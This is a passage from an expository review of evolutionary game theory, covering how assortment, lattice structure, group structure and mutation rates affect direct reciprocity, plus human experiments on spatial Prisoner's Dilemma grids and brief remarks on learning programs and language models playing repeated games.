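*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012) let mutation produce any strategy that a finite automaton can encode, with no limit on the number of states, whereas Kirchkamp's automata had at most two. With repetition alone, the population moved back and forth between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more frequent. This happened through indirect invasions, since every strategy had neutral mutants that other strategies could then invade.

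The result changed when the model included a small amount of assortment, an increased chance of meeting one's own kind. Cooperation was high in this case, and players maintained it with conditional strategies. *Repeated games with partner choice* defines assortment as the probability that a player of type i meets another player of type i, minus the probability that a player of a different type meets one. If this difference is r, a player meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population.

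In the example with TFT, ALLC and ALLD, a small r can have a large effect. At w = 0.8, a rare TFT player among defectors earns 15 with probability r and 4 otherwise, while the defectors earn 5. TFT has the advantage if r is above 1/11, or about 9%. Without assortment, rare TFT players always earn less than ALLD players.

Assortment of 10% does not prevent indirect invasions, but it raises the share of ALLC above which a new defector can spread from 37.5% to about 44% of the population. Defectors also no longer win in the end, as long as some TFT players remain. If ALLC starts at 75%, defectors peak at about 60% and then decline, because TFT does better than ALLD even when TFT is rare. A little assortment therefore helps the population recover from defection much more than it helps keep defectors out. With r above one half, ALLC could resist defectors without TFT, and reciprocity would no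 longer be necessary.

### Why a lattice is more than assortment

Players on a lattice also meet others with the same strategy more often than by chance, but there r rises and falls as clusters form and break up. More importantly, the neighbours they interact with may also compete with them for a site.

Suppose half the players on a ring are TFT, 90% of the neighbours of TFT players are TFT, and 90% of the neighbours of defectors are defectors. Then the degree of assortment, r, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. At w = 0.5, TFT players average 5.5 from each game and defectors average 2.4. If everyone competed with everyone, TFT would spread rapidly. On the ring of Nakamaru and colleagues, however, which strategy spreads depends only on the players at the edges of clusters. The TFT player at an edge scores 7 in total from its two games and the defector beside it scores 8, so the defectors advance despite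 their lower average.

The findings on assortment support the idea that clustering helps reciprocity when any automaton can arise. They do not give a threshold for a lattice, where the update rule could cancel much of the benefit.

Mutation can also reduce assortment on a lattice, but not in the mixed model, where assortment stays at r however often players mutate. Assortment on a lattice comes from copying, and each mutation can put an unlike player in the middle of a cluster. In 2012, Benjamin Allen, Arne Traulsen, Corina Tarnita and Martin Nowak calculated this effect for lattices by tracing two players' strategies back through earlier copies to find the chance that both came from the same player without a mutation on the way. High mutation rates reduced this chance and made it harder for cooperators to succeed.

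The calculation is simple for a very long line of players who copy random neighbours. Let u be the probability that a player who is about to copy a neighbour adopts a random strategy instead, and let g be the chance that two neighbours share an unmutated strategy from a common source. When one of them last changed its strategy, it copied the other neighbour half the time and a player two sites away from that neighbour half the time. The chance for two players who are two sites apart is g², so

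g = (1 − u)(1 + g²)/2.

Here g also equals the assortment r. With death-birth updating and weak selection, cooperators without memory are more common than defectors in the long run if b/c is above 2/g. For TFT against ALLD, what a strategy earns against its own kind counts (2 + g)/(2 − g) times as much as what it earns against the other. The thresholds are:

| Mutation probability | Likeness of neighbours, g | Smallest b/c, one round | Smallest b/c, TFT at w = 0.8 |
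|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.96 | 2.09 | 1.15 |
| 1% | 0.87 | 2.31 | 1.17 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 3.19 | 1.23 |
| Close to 100% | 0 | None | 1.50 |

Mutation hurts cooperators without memory most, because they depend entirely on having neighbours like themselves. It hurts TFT much less, because TFT can still retaliate when its neighbours differ from it. These figures cover only two strategies and leave out the ALLC players that make indirect invasions possible.

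### Repetition and structure together

*Multiple strategies in structured populations* (Tarnita, Wage and Nowak, 2011) combined repetition with population structure and included ALLC as well as TFT and ALLD. Players belonged to sets, which could represent islands or social institutions. They played only with the other members of their own set but competed with the whole population to reproduce. Offspring usually inherited both their parent's strategy and set, and occasionally changed one or the other. Selection was weak, and the test was whether ALLD made up less than a third of the population in the long run.

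When mutation was rare, repetition alone could not meet this test unless b/c was above 3, even if games lasted forever. Structure alone could not meet it, even with infinitely many sets, if b/c was below

1 + (ν + 3)/(ν(ν + 2)),

where ν is the population size multiplied by the chance that an offspring changes set. This threshold is 3.8 for ν = 0.5. At b = 2c and ν = 0.5, neither repetition nor structure was enough alone, but the two together could keep ALLD below a third if there were enough rounds and enough sets.

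The optimal rate of movement between sets was intermediate. If offspring almost never changed sets, the whole population eventually descended from members of one set, and if they changed constantly, set membership had little effect. In both cases, the population behaved like a well-mixed one.

Frequent mutation also removed the effect of structure. With many sets, mutation began to outweigh structure when the population size multiplied by the mutation probability was about 1 + ν. In a population of 1,000 in which offspring change sets 1% of the time, this happens at a mutation probability of about 1.1%. Structure therefore matters as long as players keep their strategies for longer than they stay in the same set.

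In a population without structure, the same formula puts ALLD's share in very long games below a third when b/c exceeds 3 if mutation is rare, but when b/c exceeds 2.5 if mutation is frequent. The threshold is lower with frequent mutation because a defector then always meets many TFT players. So although mutation weakens the part of cooperation that depends on clustering, it can slightly strengthen the part that depends on reciprocity.

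*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* found that dividing a population into groups produced more cooperation than a well-mixed population of the same size when the benefit of cooperation was small, but less when it was large. Players could use any of the 16 fixed rules based on both players' last moves, and they made occasional errors in an endless game. They usually imitated members of their own group but sometimes outsiders, and mutation was rare compared with imitation inside groups.

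The disadvantage comes from the small number of competitors in each group. Suppose that one defector enters a group of WSLS players. The defector earns b/2 per round from each of them, since WSLS cooperates with it every other time. Each WSLS player earns b − c from its own kind but loses c/2 to the defector. In a group of N players, WSLS has the higher average payoff only if

b/c > (2N − 3)/(N − 3).

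The threshold is 2 in a very large group, 2.43 in a group of ten and 5 in a group of four. In a group of three, the defector comes out ahead however large the benefit. It earns less than it would by cooperating, but it lowers its only competitors' scores even more, as a defector does on the ring.

However, outsiders tend to copy members of cooperative groups because those members have high payoffs. If the benefit is small, a well-mixed population produces little cooperation, and this advantage dominates. If the benefit is large, cooperation can evolve without dividing the population, and splitting it into small groups mainly helps defectors. Players on a lattice also compete with only a few others at a time, although their neighbourhoods overlap and so are not closed groups.

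### When more mutation means more cooperation

Studies of direct reciprocity usually assume that mutation is rare because this makes long-run averages easy to calculate. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak dropped this assumption in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) and found much more cooperation. They simulated the endlessly repeated donation game in well-mixed populations, mostly of 100 or 200 players. A player's strategy consisted of its chances of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected, and a mutation replaced both with random values.

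With very rare mutation, there was little cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was below 2. With a mutation probability of 1% to 3%, populations of 100 could cooperate at high levels even when the benefit was only slightly greater than the cost. The best mutation rate was between 3% and 5% when strategies also took the player's own last move into account.

Cooperation peaked at an intermediate mutation probability. When the probability was 100%, everyone behaved at random and cooperated half the time. As the probability fell, cooperation dropped almost to zero, rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and then fell again when mutation became very rare. Tkadlec and colleagues call the low point the valley and the high point the hump.

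They explained this pattern using only ALLD, ALLC and generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), which forgave 10% of defections. At b = 1 and c = 0.7, cooperation reached about 90% for mutation probabilities between roughly 2.5% and 6%. At mutation probabilities below about 0.4%, nearly everyone defected nearly all the time. Without ALLC, neither the valley nor the hump appeared.

Frequent mutation helps GTFT spread among defectors. GTFT earns more than ALLD only once it makes up about 26% of the population. If mutation is rare, the descendants of a single GTFT player have to reach that share by luck before they die out. Frequent mutation keeps adding GTFT players, so several can be present at once and GTFT is more likely to reach 26%.

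Once GTFT is common, mutation also stops ALLC from drifting upwards, because it keeps a few defectors in the population. If defectors make up 5% of the population, an ALLC player loses about 0.035 per round to them on average, and a GTFT player loses 0.0035. Under the copying rule in these simulations, an ALLC player who compares scores with a GTFT player switches to GTFT about 58% of the time, while a GTFT player switches to ALLC about 42% of the time. Without defectors, both figures would be 50%. By stopping ALLC from spreading, the few defectors that mutation maintains protect the population against a larger invasion of defectors.

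Too much mutation destroys the balance by making all three strategies about equally common. There are then so many ALLC players that ALLD earns the most. This is the valley, and it agrees with the earlier finding that frequent mutation can favour ALLD by supplying it with players to exploit. Unlike the earlier work, Tkadlec and colleagues found a large range of mutation rates, between very rare and overwhelming, where selection still keeps ALLC scarce.

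### Larger populations and longer memory

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), the latest step in this line of work as of August 2026, found an even stronger effect in larger populations. Each player played an endlessly repeated game with a random partner, then either copied a more successful player, with some randomness, or adopted a new strategy. Players' moves depended on the previous one or two rounds. New strategies often had some probabilities of cooperating that were very close to 0 or 1, but never exactly 0 or 1, so every player occasionally made mistakes.

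In populations of 1,000 with a mutation probability of 1%, strategies that remember one round reached the highest possible average payoff in every Prisoner's Dilemma that Nowak tried. Populations of 100 often fell short of it, especially with less mutation. Cooperation remained high in the donation game in populations of 1,000 and 10,000, even when the cost was 99.7% of the benefit.

Cooperation usually ended when reciprocators drifted towards too much forgiveness. In a large population, mutation slowed this drift by maintaining a variety of reciprocal strategies. As mutation increased, cooperative periods therefore lasted as long or longer in populations of 500 or 1,000, up to the point where mutation overwhelmed selection, but became shorter in populations of 100. Periods of defection became shorter at all three population sizes because mutation supplied more strategies like TFT. With 1,000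 players and strong selection, the population was cooperative nearly all the time for mutation probabilities between 0.5% and 5%.

No single strategy resisted every possible invasion, but a changing mixture of reciprocal strategies could keep cooperation high for long periods, which qualifies the expectation of endless cycles. These results also conflict with the 2012 automaton study, in which repetition alone produced low cooperation. The two models differ in their strategies, the length of their games and how mutation creates new strategies, so the conflict does not show that either result is wrong.

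The range of strategies that could appear still had a large effect. When Nowak allowed only the 16 nearly fixed rules based on the last round, the population did not reach the maximum payoff in any Prisoner's Dilemma. With the 65,536 nearly fixed rules based on two rounds, it reached the maximum in all of them. When new strategies had no bias towards probabilities near 0 and 1, the population reached the maximum in few games. Sun and colleagues found the advantage for fixed rules in a model with weak selection and rare mutation.

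Mutation did not always erase the effect of the starting population. In many chicken games, players earn most by taking turns, either by swapping roles every round or by letting one player exploit the other for a long time before switching. With one-round memory, populations that started with strategies for swapping every round kept the maximum payoff. Those that started with random strategies often settled on a form of the slower pattern with a lower payoff, and the swapping strategy could not invade. Two-round memory removed this problem.

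Nowak's model and that of Tkadlec and colleagues have no lattice, so mutation cannot break up clusters in them. *Dynamics of heuristics selection for cooperative behaviour* (2020) studied evolving strategies on networks and found that cooperation predominated when players had memory and mutation was low. A little mutation could help cooperation, but more tended to increase defection. Players with longer memories could withstand higher mutation rates.

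On a long line, a mutation probability of 1% raises TFT's threshold against ALLD only from 1.14 to 1.17 at w = 0.8. In the well-mixed populations, cooperation was far higher at this mutation rate than under rare mutation. If both effects carry over to a lattice with many strategies, moderate mutation should help reciprocity more than it harms clustering, at least in long games. In short games, where cooperators rely mainly on having similar neighbours, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit.

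## Experiments with people and learning programs on lattices

In the models where mutation helps cooperation most, between 0.5% and 6% of updates introduce a new strategy. People in laboratory experiments change their behaviour far more often than that, even when none of their neighbours is doing anything different. They also copy successful neighbours much less than most lattice models assume.

In nearly all of these experiments, each person makes one move per round towards all neighbours, so the experiments test only part of the theory. If three neighbours cooperate and one defects, the player must either leave the defector unpunished or punish the three cooperators as well. Players can still respond to how many of their neighbours cooperated, but they cannot practise direct reciprocity towards a single partner.

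### Sixteen players on a small grid

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues measured how people change strategy. They had 400 biology students play in groups of 16 on a 4 × 4 grid with joined edges. Each round, students chose one move to play against all four neighbours, then saw what each neighbour had done and earned. In 15 groups, the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds. In the other ten, everyone moved to a random position after each round.

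The payoffs for each pair were T = €0.40, R = €0.30, P = €0.10 and S = 0. This is a donation game in which a cooperator pays €0.10 to give a neighbour €0.30, with €0.10 added to every payoff, so b/c is 3.

Cooperation did not differ significantly between the first 15 groups, whose neighbours were fixed, and the groups whose neighbours changed. It started at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with changing ones, then declined in both. Fixed neighbours should have raised cooperation if they had let cooperators form clusters, but no stable clusters formed.

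At first, 62% of decisions matched Nowak and May's rule of copying the highest scorer nearby. This figure overstates how much people imitated, because someone who picks one of two moves at random will match the rule half the time. In the simulation that Traulsen and colleagues fitted to the data, 76% of the early decisions are random and 24% imitation. The share of decisions that did not match the rule fell by about 4% per round, from 38% at the start to about 15% at the end.

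The clearest evidence comes from players whose four neighbours had all made the same move as they had, which left them no other behaviour to copy. Cooperators in this position switched to defection 28% of the time, and defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time. The first figure is based on only 45 cases and the second on 1,400. If each player on a grid of 16 cooperators had a 28% chance of switching, all 16 would cooperate again in the next round only about once in 190 times.

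Simulations with this much random choice gave almost the same level of cooperation for fixed and changing neighbours. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the experiment, limits the conclusion to the time an experiment can last. Random choices became rarer as the game went on, so 25 rounds may have been too few for clusters to form.

It is also unclear whether these switches count as mutation. In most one-round models, a player's strategy is its move, so any change of move is a change of strategy. But a person may change moves while keeping the same strategy, such as following a fixed rule that sometimes calls for a different move or cooperating at random in a certain proportion of rounds. The experiment recorded only moves, so these possibilities are hard to tell apart.

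### Larger grids and longer games

A group of 16 leaves little room for clusters. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, therefore put 169 students on a 13 × 13 grid. Each student had eight neighbours and again made one move towards all of them. The payoffs, in euro cents, were T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with neighbours who changed every round, and 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours.

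Cooperation began above 50% in the first part but fell to a fairly steady level after about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20% throughout the second part, rose to 32% at the start of the third, and soon fell back. Fixed neighbours therefore encouraged people to try cooperating but did not keep them cooperating. When Grujić and colleagues simulated the same grid and payoffs with players who always copied the best scorer, cooperation either disappeared or became almost universal instead of settling near 20%.

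Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) ran an even larger experiment, described in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They used the same payoffs with 625 people on a 25 × 25 grid, each with four neighbours, and 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Each person again chose one move per round for all neighbours. Over 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to around 30%. Results were nearly identical on the two networks, although many imitation models predict much more cooperation when some players have far more neighbours than others. In a second phase with changing neighbours, cooperation was already low at the start.

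### Cooperation that depends on one's own last move

Most people in these experiments were conditional cooperators, whose moves depended on what their neighbours had just done. But their own last move also mattered. In the third part of the 13 × 13 experiment, people who had just cooperated were more than 50% likely to do so again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated, and the chance rose with the number of cooperators. People who had just defected seldom cooperated next, and did so slightly less often when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this "moody" conditional cooperation.

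Unlike TFT, WSLS has this dependence. It also tends to keep defecting when partners cooperate, but it returns to cooperation after mutual defection, which these people rarely did. In this they were closer to the Grim strategy, except that they occasionally cooperated again.

Grujić and colleagues tested whether people were using a noisy form of Grim by comparing the first 20 rounds with the last 20. If people had gradually given up on cooperation, those who had just cooperated should have become less likely to cooperate again. This did not happen in either of the parts with fixed neighbours. In the larger experiment, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues did find signs of a small but steady flow of people from conditional cooperation to defection, which they compare to a general form of Grim.

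Not everyone was a conditional cooperator. The 169 people fell into these groups, where "mostly" means making that move more than two thirds of the time whatever the neighbours did:

| Type of player | First part, fixed neighbours | Second part, changing neighbours | Third part, fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
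| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

A simulation with this mixture of types reproduced the level of cooperation and the spread of earnings. A simulation in which everyone followed the average rule got the level roughly right but made people's earnings too similar. The types earned about the same on average, especially in the third part, so players had little reason to switch. The nine people who always or mostly cooperated in the third part had 1.33 neighbours of their own kind on average, compared with the 0.39 expected if positions were random. Lattice models predict this clustering, but nine people are too few to provide strong evidence for it.

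Conditional cooperation is another possible explanation for the frequent switches in the smaller experiment. A player who defects among cooperators may be exploiting them, and one who cooperates among defectors may be trying to restart cooperation. Many participants in the 13 × 13 experiment said afterwards that they had wanted better results for everyone, so at least some of the apparent mutation may have been deliberate.

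It is less certain that people were reciprocating with their particular neighbours. In the 13 × 13 experiment, conditional cooperators responded in the opposite way when their neighbours changed every round, which suggests they understood that their next move would affect different people. But Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the data from the 4 × 4 grids and found the same moody pattern with fixed and changing neighbours. People on those grids seemed to respond to how cooperative the last round had been, even when most of the neighbours responsible had moved elsewhere.

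Differences in experimental design may explain part of this conflict. On the small grids, each neighbour had a 4 in 15 chance of remaining one after a reshuffle, so on average about one of the four stayed the same. On the 13 × 13 grid, the chance was only 1 in 21. The people on the larger grid had also played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours first, so they could notice the difference, whereas each student on the small grids experienced only one arrangement.

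### Do people copy success?

More than 70% of the moves on the 13 × 13 grid matched those of the best-scoring neighbour. To see how much of this was coincidence, Grujić and colleagues kept each person's sequence of moves but randomly reassigned people's positions on the grid a thousand times. The matches were about as common as before, and nobody said in the questionnaire that they had copied their best neighbour. Matches are common by chance because defectors usually score highest, so anyone who defects appears to be imitating them.

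The same test gave a slightly different result on the 4 × 4 data, where about 75% of moves matched. This was only a little more than with random positions, but the difference was statistically significant. On the 25 × 25 grid, differences in neighbours' payoffs did not help to predict people's next moves, even though the screen displayed those payoffs.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested imitation more directly in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* by comparing players who could see what their neighbours had earned with players who could not. Those who could see the payoffs imitated more successful neighbours. People on a grid therefore do imitate, but much less than in models where imitation is the only way players change strategy.

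### When the benefit exceeds the number of neighbours

Low cooperation in these experiments may be consistent with the models, because under death-birth updating, location alone favours cooperators only if b/c is greater than k. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) pointed out that most earlier experiments had not met this condition, and tested it on rings where people had one, two or three neighbours on each side. Again, each person made the same move towards every neighbour. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60.

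In the first experiment, 109 people played 50 rounds in a university laboratory, with b/c = 6 and k = 2. Cooperation stayed high and steady when neighbours were fixed and declined when they changed every round. The difference in the second half of the game was statistically significant but was based on only 13 sessions.

In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played games of 15 rounds, covering all nine combinations of b/c and k equal to 2, 4 or 6. In the three combinations with b/c greater than k, cooperation stopped falling in the second half of the game, while in the other six it continued to fall. Cooperators also became clustered only where b/c exceeded k, and there defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. When neighbours changed every round, cooperation declined even in those three combinations.

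People also experimented less where cooperation was doing well. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time when b/c exceeded k, compared with 14.1% otherwise. The very high rate of switching on the 4 × 4 grids may therefore have been partly a result of low cooperation as well as a cause of it. Rand and colleagues calculate that with a mutation rate of 5.1%, cooperation requires b/c above 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. The three favourable combinations all meet these stricter conditions.

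For payoffs that do not form a donation game, the condition uses (T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S) in place of b/c. The experiments then compare as follows:

| Experiment | Neighbours | b/c or its equivalent | Lasting benefit from fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues, 13 × 13 grid | 8 | 5.67 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 25 × 25 grid | 4 | 5.67 | No |
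| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 2 | 6 | Yes |

The 25 × 25 grid is the exception, since it met the condition and cooperation still fell. Rand and colleagues reply that this was only one grid and that its players were high-school students, who may have experimented more. They make a similar point about an earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel, which had b/c = 5 and four neighbours in one version, but whose players were not told the payoffs and had to experiment to learn them. These explanations are plausible but came after the results were known. With 625 people on the grid, a few unusual players could also hardly have determined the outcome.

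Even where the condition b/c > k predicts the result, people may not be copying anyone. When b/c is greater than k, one cooperating neighbour is enough to repay the full cost of cooperating. With b/c = 6 and k = 4, for example, cooperating costs 40 points and each cooperating neighbour gives back 60. A person who cooperates as long as this leaves them no worse off than if everyone defected would therefore follow the same condition.

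Keeping neighbours fixed also lets both cooperators cluster and people respond to those they will meet again. Rand and colleagues argue that repetition alone cannot explain their results, because cooperation also fell in the six unfavourable combinations, even though people there met the same neighbours repeatedly. That does not rule out a combined effect of clustering and repetition. In the models, TFT players who can treat each neighbour separately need far smaller benefits when games are long, but none of these four experiments tested that prediction.

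### Players who plan ahead

If people respond to their neighbours' behaviour but seldom copy success, we need another rule to explain why having fewer neighbours might help. Della Rossa, Dercole and Di Meglio (2020), in *Direct Reciprocity and Model-Predictive Strategy Update Explain the Network Reciprocity*, propose that players look several rounds ahead. In their model, each player uses TFT or ALLD and treats every neighbour separately. From time to time, a player works out what each strategy would earn over the next h rounds, assuming its neighbours keep their current strategies, and chooses the better one.

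Consider a defector with one TFT neighbour and k − 1 defecting neighbours. If it switches to TFT, it opens by cooperating with everyone, which costs c for each of the k − 1 defectors. The TFT neighbour is still retaliating for the last defection, so the two then take turns cooperating, and the new TFT player pays c in one round and gains b in the next. If h is even, this is worth (b − c)h/2. Continuing to defect would earn nothing, because the TFT neighbour would keep retaliating. Switching therefore pays if

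b/c > 1 + 2(k − 1)/h.

If h is odd, the period ends on a round in which the new TFT player cooperates and gets nothing back, and the condition becomes b/c > 1 + 2k/(h − 1). Players who look only one round ahead never switch to TFT. For players who look two rounds ahead, the condition is b/c > k, the same as for cooperators without memory. But TFT cannot take over in that case, because some TFT players would gain by defecting against neighbours who are about to cooperate.

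With three or more rounds, TFT can spread from a single player to an entire lattice. But only about half of all moves are cooperative even when everyone uses TFT, because the newcomer and its TFT neighbours keep taking turns defecting. The same thing happened to Kirchkamp's automata when a player changed strategy and its neighbours remembered its old behaviour. Della Rossa and colleagues solve this with a variant in which a player who has just adopted TFT forgives one defection by any neighbour it believes to be using TFT. This gives full cooperation and lowers the threshold to 1 + k/(h − 1).

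| Rounds ahead | TFT, four neighbours | TFT, eight neighbours | Forgiving variant, four neighbours | Forgiving variant, eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.33 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

These values of b/c come from theorems for networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, such as lattices. In simulations on irregular networks of 1,000 players, doubling the average number of neighbours also raised the thresholds. More neighbours make cooperation harder in this model because a player who switches to TFT has to risk cooperating on the first move with each of them.

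Players in this model choose by calculation instead of copying. A player surrounded by defectors never switches to TFT, because it would lose c to each of them and gain nothing. A lattice full of defectors is therefore still an absorbing state, and TFT can spread only if at least one player starts with it.

The model shows that planning could make the network affect behaviour, but Della Rossa and colleagues did not fit it to people's decisions. It also gives players only two strategies and leaves out spontaneous switching, which was common in the experiments. They recommend testing the model by letting people choose a separate move for each neighbour and sometimes decline to play. When people must make the same move towards every neighbour, someone who defects to avoid being exploited looks the same as a committed defector. They know of one experiment that allowed separate moves, on a network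 whose links could change, and report that this favoured cooperation.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

Computer programs that learn by reinforcement also change their behaviour without copying. A common type estimates the value of each move in each situation, updates the estimate after every round, and usually chooses the move with the higher value. If the situation includes each neighbour's last move separately, the program can learn something like TFT. If the situation includes only the number of cooperating neighbours, and the program makes one move towards them all, the program has the same restriction as the people in the experiments.

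The program occasionally chooses a move at random to test whether another move has become better. Like mutation, this exploration can bring back a move that everyone has abandoned. But a single random move barely changes the program's payoff estimates, so at first it is closer to an execution error than to a mutation. The program's strategy changes only if the resulting payoffs shift those estimates enough.

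Even a little exploration often interrupts cooperation. If two neighbouring programs have learned to cooperate and each chooses at random in 10% of rounds, each defects by accident in 5% of rounds, so at least one does so about once every ten rounds. Whether cooperation survives then depends on how they have learned to respond to a defection. Programmers often reduce exploration as training goes on, much as people on the 4 × 4 grids made fewer random choices in later rounds. Once exploration stops, a program can no longer find out whether a move it has abandoned would now give a higher payoff.

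A language model can play a repeated game without copying or this kind of learning. Its move depends on its earlier training and on the instructions and record of past rounds in its input. If it selects words partly at random, it can make different moves after the same history, but this variation is again closer to execution error than to mutation.
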